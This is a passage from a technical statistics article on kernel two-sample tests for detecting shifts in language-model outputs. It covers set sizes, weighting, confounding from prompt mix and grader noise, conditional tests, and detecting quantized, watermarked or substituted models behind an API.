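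This method needs both collections to have sets in the same size band. If all of last month's sets have 50 outputs and all of today's have 5, the only available labelling is the real one, so the p-value is always 1. The method also changes the hypothesis to whether sets of a given size have the same distribution of latent distributions in both periods. The test will therefore not detect a change that consists only of long sessions becoming more common. An operator who wants to detect changes in the system, but not in how people use it, may prefer this.

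### Dividing the replies to one prompt again

When the daily check, with 5 replies per prompt, uses the same prompts as the baseline, with 50, a better solution is to shuffle replies within each prompt. If the system hasn't changed and every request starts in a fresh context, all 55 replies to a prompt are independent draws from one distribution. The operator can therefore pool them and pick 5 at random as the new set, separately for every prompt. Each shuffle preserves both set sizes, and the test is exact without discarding any replies. Swapping a prompt's entire old and new sets would fail because it would exchange a set of 50 with a set of 5.

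A suitable statistic is the sum over prompts of the squared MMD between old and new replies. There are about 3.5 million ways to choose 5 replies from 55, so even a single prompt can give a very small p-value. But the method assumes the replies are interchangeable across the two dates. Periodic variation like that Tschisgale and Wulff measured in GPT-4o would break that assumption, as would any other condition that all the new replies share.

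### A linear outer kernel

The last option replaces the Gaussian outer kernel with the inner product of two embeddings. Estimation error has mean zero, so it averages out when the comparison is linear. If the statistic leaves out each set's similarity to itself, the expected distance between the collections is the same for sets of 5 as for sets of 50. In the quality-score example, the test compares the average of last month's set averages with the average of today's set averages.

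As the refusal example showed, this kernel measures only the distance between the pooled distributions, with every set weighted equally. Wang (2021) makes a similar choice in *Two-sample inference for sparse functional data*, testing only whether the average curves differ when each curve has few, irregular readings.

Nor does removing the bias make the shuffle exact. Set averages still have variance 0.45 in one collection and 0.27 in the other, and shuffling treats them as having a common variance. With equal numbers of sets on each side, the errors cancel and the false-alarm rate is close to 5%. With unequal numbers they don't. Suppose the operator has 1,000 baseline sets of 50 and 50 new sets of 5. The difference between the two averages has variance

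$$\frac{0.27}{1000}+\frac{0.45}{50}=0.0093$$

but most sets in the shuffled pool are large ones with low variance, so shuffling gives only about 0.0059. The false-alarm rate is about 12%. If the baseline sets have 5 outputs and the new ones have 50, shuffling overstates the variance instead, and the rate falls to about 1%.

Comparing the means of two groups with different variances is called the Behrens–Fisher problem. The usual approach is to divide the difference in means by a standard error that allows each group its own variance, then recompute this ratio, rather than the raw difference, each time the data are shuffled. This makes the false-alarm rate approximately correct in large samples, but the rate is harder to control in small ones. In simulations with 40 clusters of data, *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (2022) found that unequal variances made every rank test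 it compared slightly less accurate. *Te Test* (2022) discusses exact procedures for normal data that estimate both variances from a first sample and then collect as many further observations as those estimates require. An operator comparing today's sessions with last month's could collect more only of today's.

With the linear kernel, these unequal variances raise the false-alarm rate in the quality-score example to about 13% at worst, however many sets the operator collects. With the Gaussian outer kernel, the rate approaches 100% as the number of sets grows. The linear kernel is therefore a useful fallback when the sizes don't overlap and cutting would waste too much data, provided the operator is content to test only the pooled average.

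## How do the number and size of sets affect detection?

Cutting sets down to a common size often reduces power less than you would expect from the number of discarded outputs, because the later outputs in a set add less information than the first few. For the same reason, an operator with a fixed number of outputs usually detects shifts better with many small sets than with a few large ones.

In the quality-score example, latent means have variance 0.25 and scores within a set have variance 1. The mean of a collection of N sets with n outputs each has variance

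$$\frac{1}{N}\left(0.25+\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{1+0.25\,n}{Nn}$$

If each collection has 2,500 outputs in total, the variance of its mean score grows with the set size, from 0.0009 for 500 sets of 5 to 0.0054 for 50 sets of 50. If every score in one collection rises by 0.15, comparing the two collections' means detects the rise about 94% of the time with the small sets and 30% with the large ones.

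Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, use the same reasoning to score language models on maths problems from one completion per prompt. Because of the design effect, k completions of one prompt carry as much information as k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is again the correlation within a set. They measured correlations from 0.03 to 0.67 across ten models. At 0.67, four completions carried only as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

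As k grows, this value approaches 1/ρ, so no set in the quality-score example is worth more than five independent outputs. Correlations are often weaker in other fields. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching sites. With correlations in that range, a large set can be worth 10 to 100 independent outputs.

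### When larger sets help

Smaller sets improve detection only up to a point when the shift is in the shape of each latent distribution. The table compares two shifts, each with 2,500 outputs per side. In the first, every score rises by 0.15. The second is the earlier example, in which the variances of 0.25 and 1 swap places and the pooled distribution stays the same. The last two columns give the squared set-level distance divided by the null standard deviation of the statistic, for a Gaussian outer kernel with H = 1. Larger values mean more power.

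| Sets × outputs per set | Variance of the collection's mean | Every score rises by 0.15 | Variances swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 0.0005 | 11 | 0 |
| 1,250 × 2 | 0.0006 | 10 | 13 |
| 500 × 5 | 0.0009 | 7.5 | 21 |
| 50 × 50 | 0.0054 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

Single outputs are best for the first shift but useless for the second, for which sets of about five are best. With a fixed total number of outputs, the large-sample variance of an estimate of ρ is proportional to (1 + (n−1)ρ)²/(n−1), which is smallest at

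$$n=1+\frac{1}{\rho}$$

That is 6 outputs when ρ is 0.2, but 51 when ρ is 0.02. An operator therefore needs long sessions to tell whether nearly identical sessions have started to diverge.

Some shifts cannot be detected from small sets. Suppose the system refuses 30% of requests in half the sessions of collection C and 70% in the other half. In collection D, it refuses 90% in a fifth of the sessions and 40% in the rest. The refusal rates have mean 0.5 and variance 0.04 in both collections. With two requests per session, the number of refusals has the same distribution in C and D, so no test can tell them apart. With 20 requests per session, about 14% of the sessions in D have 18 or more refusals, compared with 2% in C. In general, sets of n yes-or-no outputs reveal only the first n moments of the rates (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ).

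### Choosing a set size

Cost can also justify larger sets. If starting a new set costs c times as much as adding one output to an existing set, the set size that gives the most precise mean for a fixed budget is

$$n=\sqrt{c\times\frac{\text{variance within sets}}{\text{variance between sets}}}$$

In the quality-score example, the operator should collect about 2√c replies per prompt, where c is the cost of writing a prompt divided by the cost of generating and grading a reply. If an expert has to write each prompt and c is 25, that is about ten replies per prompt.

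The supply of prompts can also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of model calls between test items, rewordings of the prompt and repeats. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so its procedure first uses the calls on new items. It turns to rewordings after using all the available items, when a strategy that only added items could not reduce its error any further.

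*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against judging a model by a single generation, because differences among one model's replies to the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance. This doesn't conflict with the advice to use many small sets, because taking one reply to each of 500 prompts averages out that randomness.

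If the operator uses the same prompts in both periods, stable differences between prompts cancel, and the number of prompts matters less. When every prompt's scores shift by the same amount, 50 prompts with 50 replies each detect a change in the mean as well as 500 prompts with 5 replies each. If the shift differs between prompts, more prompts still help, because the operator needs to know how the shift varies.

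Often the number of sets is fixed instead. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the example of medical trials limited to the general practices that agree to take part, where enlarging each group brings only a limited gain in precision. Similarly, for an operator with 50 sets on each side, raising the set size from 50 outputs to infinity would reduce the variance of each collection's mean only from 0.0054 to 0.0050. Even then, the smallest rise the operator could detect with 80% power would be about 0.28.

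### The smallest possible p-value

Having too few sets can make it impossible to report a shift, whatever their size, as in the earlier example with three sets on each side. The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to assign the labels, or twice that if both sides have the same number of sets, because swapping the two labels then leaves the statistic unchanged.

| Sets on the two sides | Labellings | Smallest p-value |
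|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

These figures assume no ties other than those from swapping the two sides. Adding a fourth set to one side makes a 5% test possible, but adding a fourth to the other side as well does not lower the minimum p-value further.

A test that can report a shift may still have little power. With four sets on each side and a comparison of means, the test reports a shift at the 5% level only if every set on one side scores higher than every set on the other. If the latent means rise by 0.5, which is one standard deviation, this happens about 14% of the time, even with unlimited outputs in every set.

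Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi (2022), in *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, recommend at least five units per treatment for laboratory experiments. For smaller experiments, they propose resampling the observations within each unit many times and shuffling the treatment labels after each resampling. In one simulated example with three units per treatment, the smallest p-value ordinarily possible was 0.10, but their method gave 0.043. They report that the method keeps the false-alarm rate near its nominal level in simulations.

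However, the finer p-values do not come from new information about how units differ. When each unit has many observations, resampling barely changes its average. About half of the resampled statistics for the real labelling then fall just below the observed one, which lowers the minimum p-value from 0.10 to around 0.05. The method also lacks the exact guarantee of an ordinary permutation test, so an operator who can collect two more sets per side should do so instead of resampling.

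### How much weight should a large set get?

Bellot and van der Schaar claim that their size weights give the highest power. Their argument has three steps:

1. Assume that all the randomness comes from estimating the embeddings. The variance of a set's embedding is then proportional to $1/n_i$.
2. Conclude that the variance of the similarity $K(\hat\mu_i,\hat\mu_j)$ is proportional to $1/(n_in_j)$.
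3. Weight each similarity by the inverse of its variance, which gives $w_i\propto n_i$.

The second step is wrong because the delta method, used here to approximate the variance, gives a sum of terms in $1/n_i$ and $1/n_j$, not a product. The first step is a more important problem. If all the randomness came from within sets, every set would have the same latent distribution, and a set-level test would be unnecessary.

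For a comparison of means, the best weights take both sources of variation into account:

$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{0.25+1/n_i}$$

Suppose a collection has 250 sets of 5 and 250 sets of 50. The variance of its weighted mean is then:

| Weights | Weight of a large set relative to a small one | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 10 | 0.00091 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.00072 |
| Best | 1.67 | 0.00068 |

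Size weights do worst here, only slightly better than throwing away all the small sets, which would give 0.00108. A large set has ten times as many outputs as a small one, but its average is only 1.67 times as precise.

Variation in set size also complicates planning. Lauer, Kleinman and Reich (2015) note in *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials* that researchers usually plan with a fixed mean cluster size, although actual sizes can vary widely. In this example, an operator who planned with the mean size of 27.5 and used equal weights would expect a variance of 0.00057 instead of 0.00072.

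Weighting sets by size helps when the sets differ little from one another or are all small. With the sizes above, it beats equal weighting if the correlation within sets is below about 0.1. It also raised power in the cystic fibrosis study, where no patient had more than about eight recordings.

For general outputs, an operator can estimate suitable weights from kernel values. Let a be the average similarity between two different outputs in the same set, and b the average similarity between outputs in different sets. For a Gaussian inner kernel, the variance within sets is 1 − a and the variance between sets is a − b, so

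$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{(a-b)+(1-a)/n_i}$$

The operator should estimate a and b from the pooled data, ignoring which side each set came from, so that the weights don't depend on the labels being shuffled. These weights are optimal for a linear comparison of embeddings, but they are only a reasonable choice for a Gaussian outer kernel. Without a reliable estimate of a − b, equal weights are a safer default for long sessions than size weights.

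### When set size is related to content

Weights can also change the question that the test answers. With equal weights, a collection's mean describes the average session. With size weights, it describes the average reply. If $\theta$ is a session's mean score and n its size, the two averages differ by

$$\frac{\mathbb E[n\theta]}{\mathbb E[n]}-\mathbb E[\theta]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n,\theta)}{\mathbb E[n]}$$

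Weighting every set equally and weighting every output equally give the same mean only if set size and score are uncorrelated. Statisticians call a relationship between a group's size and its outcomes informative cluster size. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) distinguishes outcomes that depend on group size from treatment effects that depend on group size. For a difference in means, the two weightings give different results only when the treatment effect depends on size.

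For example, suppose each period has 250 sessions of 5 replies and 250 of 50, and an update lowers scores by 0.3 in the short sessions only. The mean score falls by 0.15 if sessions are weighted equally and by 0.027 if they are weighted by number of replies. A comparison of means would detect the change about 98% of the time with equal weights and about 10% of the time with size weights. If the update lowered scores by 0.3 in the long sessions only, the size-weighted mean would fall by 0.27, and the comparison would usually detect the change with either weighting.

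The first case is a serious concern if bad answers make users leave early, because weighting sessions by size would then give the least weight to the sessions that the fault harmed most.

*Saturation in G* (2026) recommends choosing between the two averages based on whether the researcher cares about the average individual or the average cluster. An operator who wants to know how often users have a bad session should weight sessions equally, while one who wants to know the share of bad replies should weight them by size. For the RMMD, the two averages can differ even if every session shifts by the same amount, because the statistic is not a simple difference in mean scores.

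Running the test with both weightings can show whether set size matters. *What is estimated in cluster randomized crossover trials with informative sizes?* (2025) uses a gap between weighted and unweighted estimates as a sign of informative size, but describes this check as only qualitative, not a statistical test. The operator should choose the main weighting in advance, since reporting a shift when either p-value is below 0.05 could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 10%.

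### When only some sets are affected

Faults often affect only some sessions. Suppose a fraction e of today's sessions come from a faulty meta-distribution $\mathcal M_A$ and the rest still come from last month's $\mathcal M_P$:

$$\mathcal M_Q=(1-e)\,\mathcal M_P+e\,\mathcal M_A$$

A mean embedding is an average, so the embedding of this mixture is the same mixture of the two embeddings. The difference between today's embedding and last month's is therefore e times the difference between the faulty and normal embeddings, and

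$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\mathcal M_P,\mathcal M_Q)=e^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(\mathcal M_P,\mathcal M_A)$$

In Liu and colleagues' large-sample approximation, the test rejects when N times the squared statistic exceeds a constant threshold, so N must grow in proportion to 1/e² as e falls.

In the quality-score example with sets of 50, about 20 sets on each side give roughly 80% power if every set mean falls by 0.5. If the same fault affects fewer sessions, the operator needs many more:

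| Share of sessions affected | Squared distance, relative to all affected | Sets needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 16% | 0.0256 | about 780 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | about 200,000 |

The 16% row matches the share of requests that the Claude Sonnet 4 routing error affected in its worst hour, although that figure is for requests, not sessions.

Narrowing the comparison to one category of session can recover much of the lost power. If a fault affects 1% of all sessions but occurs only in coding sessions, which make up a tenth of the traffic, it affects 10% of coding sessions. The operator then needs about 2,000 coding sessions on each side, or 20,000 sessions of total traffic, instead of 200,000. However, testing many categories separately requires a stricter significance level for each test.

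The 1/e² rule applies when ordinary differences between sessions are large enough to hide the fault. If affected sessions are unmistakable, the operator can count them instead, and the number of sessions needed grows only as 1/e. For example, if a fault makes 1% of sessions refuse every request and no normal session does so, 600 new sessions will contain about six such cases. Six cases against none in 600 old sessions gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. However, the operator has to know in advance what to count.

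## Can the test ignore noise and other nuisance variation?

The set-level test can ignore nuisance variation only if that variation has the same distribution in both collections. The variation then makes real shifts harder to detect, but it doesn't cause false alarms. If the noise level or the mix of prompts changes between the collections, the test reports the change as a shift, because noise and prompt mix are both part of the latent distributions.

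In the quality-score example, suppose an unreliable grader adds independent noise with variance 1 to every score in both periods. The sets are still exchangeable, so the false-alarm rate doesn't change. But with 500 sets of 5 from each period, a comparison of means detects a rise of 0.15 about 84% of the time instead of 94%.

If the grader is unreliable only in the new period, set averages have variance 0.45 in one collection and 0.65 in the other. With a Gaussian outer kernel and H = 1, the squared distance is about 0.005 even though the system hasn't changed. That is nearly four null standard deviations, so the test would usually report a shift. Small sets cause a similar problem, but it shrinks as the sets grow. Larger sets don't remove the effect of grader noise, because the noise is part of $P_i$. With a characteristic inner kernel, they only make it easier to detect.

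### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose a system scores 0.2 on hard prompts and 0.8 on easy ones. Last month users sent equal numbers of each, but today 60% of prompts are hard. The average score falls from

$$0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.8=0.50\quad\text{to}\quad0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8=0.44$$

although the model is the same. If each session contains only one type of prompt and there are 1,000 sessions on each side, a comparison of means would report a shift more than 99% of the time. This is not an error in the test, since the meta-distribution really has changed. But it is the wrong answer for an operator who wants to know whether the model has changed.

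A change in the mix of prompts can also hide a real shift. If the share of hard prompts fell from 60% to 50% while the model got worse by 0.06 on both types, the average would stay at 0.44.

Real prompts change this much and more. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared groups of prompts with MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1 on which lower values mean a larger shift. It averaged 0.96 for random splits of the data, 0.61 between groups of users, 0.54 between earlier prompts and those of a later month, and 0.05 between regions. The shift was larger between periods that were further apart, and in a small sample they read, later prompts tended to be longer and more specific. They filtered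 for English prompts, but one of their examples from Paris is in French, so language may explain some of the regional difference.

A shift in prompts can also matter by itself. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned models on one group of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts like those in the evaluation. Across regions, the mismatched models lost about 88% of comparisons and won about 1%, as judged by GPT-4o. An operator may therefore want to know about changes in prompts, but separately from changes in the model.

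### Comparing replies to the same prompt

The most direct remedy is to compare replies only with other replies to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, build this into the kernel. For a prompt c with reply x, and a prompt c′ with reply x′, they use

$$k\bigl((c,x),(c',x')\bigr)=\mathbf 1\{c=c'\}\,\tilde k(x,x')$$

which is zero unless the prompts match. If prompt c makes up a share π(c) of both samples, the squared distance is

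$$\sum_c\pi(c)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_c,Q_c)$$

where $P_c$ and $Q_c$ are the distributions of old and new replies to c. When all prompts are equally common, as in Gao and colleagues' simulations, this is proportional to the average MMD within a prompt.

The kernel does not remove a change in the mix by itself. If the shares differ between the periods, the distance becomes

$$\sum_c\lVert\pi_P(c)\,\mu_{P,c}-\pi_Q(c)\,\mu_{Q,c}\rVert^2$$

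where $\mu_{P,c}$ and $\mu_{Q,c}$ are the mean embeddings of the old and new replies. This is positive even when the replies to each prompt have the same distribution as before. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing both samples from the same distribution of prompts. An operator working from logs should instead calculate a separate MMD for each prompt, then combine them using the same weights for both periods.

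Those weights determine how much rare prompts count. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) describes three levels of conditional MMD. When the kernel only checks whether two prompts are identical, the levels weight each prompt's squared MMD by 1, π(c) and π(c)², respectively. A prompt that makes up 1% of traffic therefore gets a weight of 1, 0.01 or 0.0001. A test that uses the last weighting, which Gao and colleagues' kernel produces, could easily miss a fault confined to rare prompts.

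This remedy cannot detect faults that affect only prompts outside the comparison. Users seldom send exactly the same prompt twice, so the operator usually has to choose a list of prompts and send them for the test.

### Shuffling within strata

When exact matches are scarce, the operator can group similar sessions into strata, such as coding and translation, and shuffle the labels only within each stratum. If each period in the example has 1,000 sessions, there are 500 old and 600 new hard sessions, and 500 old and 400 new easy ones. Every shuffle keeps these numbers, so every shuffled "new" collection also averages 0.44, and the fall from 0.50 no longer counts as evidence of a shift. As with the bands of set sizes, it is better to compute the statistic within each stratum and add the results.

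The test is exact if sessions within a stratum are exchangeable. That assumption fails if the mix of sessions changes within a stratum, for example if coding sessions become harder. Narrower strata reduce that risk but leave fewer sessions to compare in each. The test also can't detect a shift if the only change is that one stratum becomes more common.

### Conditioning on a continuous context

Some nuisance variables, such as the time of day or an embedding of the user's first message, don't fall into natural strata. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) presents a test for this situation. In its example, a vision model receives a batch of images taken at night. The batch may contain only wolves and owls without being cause for alarm, but owls in a daytime batch would be a real change.

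The null hypothesis is that outputs have the same distribution as before given their context, for every context that occurs in the new data. The test works as follows:

1. Hold out some of the new contexts, for example a quarter of them.
2. For each held-out context, use regression to estimate the mean embedding of old outputs and the mean embedding of new outputs in that context. Outputs from similar contexts get the most weight.
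3. Average the squared distance between the two embeddings over the held-out contexts.
4. Train a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that an output with context c comes from the new period.
5. Relabel each output at random as "new" with probability e(c), recompute the statistic, and repeat many times to get a p-value.

The fifth step replaces the ordinary shuffle. In the prompt example, e(c) is 600/1,100 = 0.55 for hard sessions and 400/900 = 0.44 for easy ones, so the relabelled collections keep the real mix of hard and easy sessions on average. The false-alarm rate is only approximately correct because it depends on how well the classifier estimates e(c). The method also assumes that outputs are independent given their contexts. If replies within a session depend on each other, the operator should relabel whole sessions, giving each session one embedding and one context.

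In Cobb and Van Looveren's simulations, even slightly narrowing the range of contexts made the ordinary MMD test badly miscalibrated, while their test remained calibrated. However, their calibration check would usually have missed a false-alarm rate that was a few percentage points too high. They also tried selecting old data to match the new contexts and then running an ordinary test. This controlled false alarms in a simple simulation with one numerical context, but not when the context was an estimated probability of belonging to a subpopulation, or in an image experiment where the context was a model's predictions for six classes.

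Removing nuisance variation can also increase power. The context-aware test was more powerful than the ordinary one when only one or two of the six image classes had changed, and equally powerful when three or more had.

All such tests need assumptions about how outputs depend on context. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* proves that when context is continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every distribution satisfying the null hypothesis has power at most α against every alternative. Intuitively, no two sessions have exactly the same context, so any difference between their outputs could come from an extremely irregular dependence on context. Cobb and Van Looveren's test has power because its regression assumes that similar contexts lead to similar outputs. Stratification avoids the impossibility result by assuming that all contexts within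 a stratum can be treated as the same.

*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence bounds from the regression to identify the contexts in which the two conditional expectations differ, which a single p-value does not show. An operator could learn, for example, that replies changed only for long prompts.

### Features that ignore symmetric noise

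If the nuisance is noise in the scores themselves, there may be no context to condition on. In *Testing and Learning on Distributions with Symmetric Noise Invariance*, Law, Yau and Sejdinovic (2017) instead remove certain kinds of noise from the features. Bellot and van der Schaar cite this work, but their test uses ordinary features.

The method uses the characteristic function of a distribution,

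$$\varphi_X(\omega)=\mathbb E\,e^{i\omega X}=\mathbb E\cos(\omega X)+i\,\mathbb E\sin(\omega X)$$

Suppose the observed score is X = X₀ + E, where X₀ is the true score and E is independent noise. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs, so $\varphi_X=\varphi_{X_0}\varphi_E$. If the noise is symmetric around zero, $\varphi_E(\omega)$ is a real number. If it is also positive at every frequency, the noise changes the length of $\varphi_X(\omega)$ but not its direction in the complex plane. Dividing by the length therefore removes the noise:

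$$\rho_X(\omega)=\frac{\varphi_X(\omega)}{|\varphi_X(\omega)|}=\frac{\varphi_{X_0}(\omega)}{|\varphi_{X_0}(\omega)|}$$

Law and colleagues call this the phase function. An operator would use it in the set-level test by averaging cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) over each set for every random frequency ω, then scaling each pair of averages to length 1. Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t noise satisfy the conditions, but uniform noise doesn't because its characteristic function is negative at some frequencies. Errors on a bounded scale can also violate the conditions, since any error in scoring a reply whose true score is the maximum must lower its score.

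The phase function also discards real information. For scores distributed as N(θ, s²),

$$\varphi(\omega)=e^{i\omega\theta}e^{-s^2\omega^2/2},\qquad\rho(\omega)=e^{i\omega\theta}$$

so the phase depends only on the mean. In the quality-score example, an update that made replies much less consistent within each session would be invisible if the mean stayed the same. Law and colleagues argue that real differences usually involve some asymmetry, which the phase function can still detect, but they also give two distributions with different shapes and the same phase function.

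With finite data, the estimated phase is only approximately free of noise. Gaussian noise with variance 4 shrinks the pair at ω = 1 to $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, of its original length. The sampling error in a set of 50 is about 0.14, so the estimated direction is mostly random. If the noise differs between the periods, the precision of the phase features also differs, and the sets are no longer exchangeable. In Law and colleagues' simulations, which compared individual observations rather than sets, a phase-based permutation test produced too many false alarms when the noise was large.

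Their second test avoids this problem. If X and Y have the same true distribution and noise of the required kind, X − Y is symmetric around zero, even if X is noisier than Y. The test therefore computes X − Y for half of the pairs and Y − X for the other half, and checks whether the two groups of differences have the same distribution. It controlled false alarms even when the noise levels differed greatly, but it had less power because it splits the data.

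Law and colleagues recommend running a noise-invariant test alongside an ordinary one. On four low-level measurements from simulated particle collisions, the ordinary test detected a difference between collisions that produce Higgs bosons and those that don't, while the noise-invariant test detected one only about 5% of the time at every sample size. Symmetric noise could explain why the tests disagreed, but so could low power in the noise-invariant test.

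### Kernels that ignore a group of transformations

Other nuisances are transformations of the output, such as a delay in a recording or the order in which a list appears. Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*, average the kernel over every transformed version of both outputs:

$$k_G(x,y)=\mathbb E_{g,g'}\,k(gx,\,g'y)$$

Here g and g′ are drawn independently at random from a group, which is a set of transformations where any two can be combined and each can be undone. An output's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. The averaged kernel depends only on the orbits, so the test compares two distributions of orbits. Under the null hypothesis that these distributions are equal, the orbits are exchangeable, so the ordinary permutation test remains exact. Some groups, such as shifts of any length in time,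 have no uniform distribution to draw g from, so Giacofci and colleagues add a weighting function that keeps the average finite.

In simulations with 20 noisy signals per sample, the invariant test's false-alarm rate stayed near 5% when the samples differed only in timing, while the ordinary test's rate rose as the timing gap grew. When the signals' shapes differed, the invariant test generally had more power than both the ordinary test and a procedure that first lined up the signals. On recordings of normal and abnormal heart sounds, the invariant test's power rose with sample size, while the power of the other two stayed near 5%.

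For an AI system, each output might be a list of ratings for four options, in the order they appeared. There are 24 possible orders, so the averaged kernel is the mean of 24 × 24 = 576 kernel values. But if an update made the system favour whichever option came first, a test using this kernel could not detect it. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) gives a way to check for this by testing whether reordering the input reorders the ratings in the same way. Paraphrasing is harder to handle because rewordings don't naturally form a group, so averaging the kernel can't simply make a test respond only to meaning.

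### Unmeasured nuisances

Conditional tests can only adjust for what the logs record. If the logs record a session's topic but not its difficulty, a test that conditions on topic will still report the change from 50% to 60% hard prompts as a shift.

Adjusting for an imperfect measurement of the nuisance removes only part of its effect. Suppose a classifier labels prompts as hard or easy and is right 90% of the time. The average score falls from 0.26 to 0.24 among prompts labeled hard and from 0.74 to 0.71 among those labeled easy, because easy prompts make up a smaller share of each group than before. These falls are less than half the original 0.06, but a test with enough sessions would still detect them. Sending a fixed list of prompts, or randomly assigning current sessions to the old and new versions of the system, avoids the need to measure the nuisance.

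### Periods with few prompts in common

A conditional test can't compare replies to prompts that occur in only one period. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* and Moskvichev and colleagues both assume that every context possible in one period is possible in the other. Cobb and Van Looveren require only that contexts in the new data could also have occurred in the old data. Their assumption allows a new batch to cover only some of the old contexts, but it doesn't hold when people start using the system in a new way.

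Even when the periods' contexts overlap, the overlap may contain too little data. One approach in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* weights the sessions of one period so that its contexts match those of the other. Suppose a type of session made up 1% of 1,000 old sessions but makes up half of the new ones. Each of the ten old sessions of that type gets a weight of 50, and each of the others gets a weight of about 0.5. The 1,000 weighted sessions then estimate an average only about as precisely as 40 equally weighted ones would. If a type of session is entirely new, the operator has to leave it out of the comparison and report its arrival separately.

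### When the model changes the supposed nuisance

Reply length affects many scores, but treating it as a nuisance can hide a change in the model. Suppose long replies score 0.2, short replies score 0.8, and an update raises the share of long replies from 50% to 60%. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.44, as in the prompt example, and a test that conditions on length finds no shift. Here, however, the model caused the fall. Because the numbers are identical in the two cases, no statistical test can distinguish them without information about what determines the conditioning variable.

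Conditioning on length can also make quality appear to shift. Suppose an update adds a harmless closing sentence to every reply, which moves a fifth of the short replies into the long category without affecting any scores. The average score for long replies rises from 0.20 to 0.30, although the overall average remains 0.50.

An operator who wants to detect changes in the model should condition only on information that was fixed before the model replied, such as the date, the user's language or the first message. Later messages are partly reactions to the model's replies, so conditioning on a topic label based on the whole conversation can hide part of a real shift. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest conditioning on the model's own predictions, which is suitable when only the inputs may have changed, but not when the model may have changed. Over long periods, the model can influence even first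 messages, because users learn what it does well and those it serves badly may stop using it.

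## What have kernel tests detected in language model outputs?

Kernel tests have detected compressed, watermarked, fine-tuned and substituted language models from a few hundred replies to fixed prompts. Most of this research is about how a customer who pays a company for access to a named model can check whether the company really runs that model. The customer can't inspect the model's weights but can send prompts through the company's API. Gao and colleagues treat this as a two-sample problem, comparing replies from the API with replies from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API at an earlier date.

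### A kernel for strings

Their kernel, which compares only replies to the same prompt, counts the positions where both have the same token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step:

$$\tilde k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here L is the maximum length, and padding fills out shorter replies. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" have a similarity of 2. Gao and colleagues call this the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ.

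The kernel's feature vector has one entry for every combination of position and token, so the squared distance for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\bigl(P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\bigr)^2$$

With the Hamming kernel, the test compares how often each token appears at each position, but not how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both models produce "yes" at each position half the time, so the distance between their output distributions is zero even though they differ, which means the kernel is not characteristic.

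The characteristic alternatives do worse on small samples. The simplest assigns a similarity of 1 to identical replies and 0 to all other pairs, but two 50-token replies are almost never identical. In one comparison, its power was 4% to 5% against three changes that the Hamming kernel detected 79% to 100% of the time. Another kernel, $e^{-d}$, where d is the number of edits that turn one reply into the other, reached 14% to 16% against the same changes. This is probably because its bandwidth is far too narrow, since two replies 30 edits apart have a similarity of about $10^{-13}$.

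### Power against known changes

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages for the model to continue. They compared 250 replies from an altered model with 250 from the original, an average of ten per prompt from each model, and cut every reply off at 50 tokens. Some alterations quantized the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Another added a watermark, which biases word choice so that software can later recognise the text.

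The median power was 77.4%, but power varied greatly between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The Hamming test usually detected 8-bit compression in Llama-3 8B but almost never detected the same compression in the model's successor. It was also weak against 16-bit weights, the mildest compression. With up to 100 replies per prompt, other tests detected that change reliably, while the Hamming test improved only slowly, which suggests that its features miss much of the difference.

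Larger changes were easier to find. The test had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B after a single pass on 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every substitution of one model for another, except that power was lower for some pairs within the Llama family.

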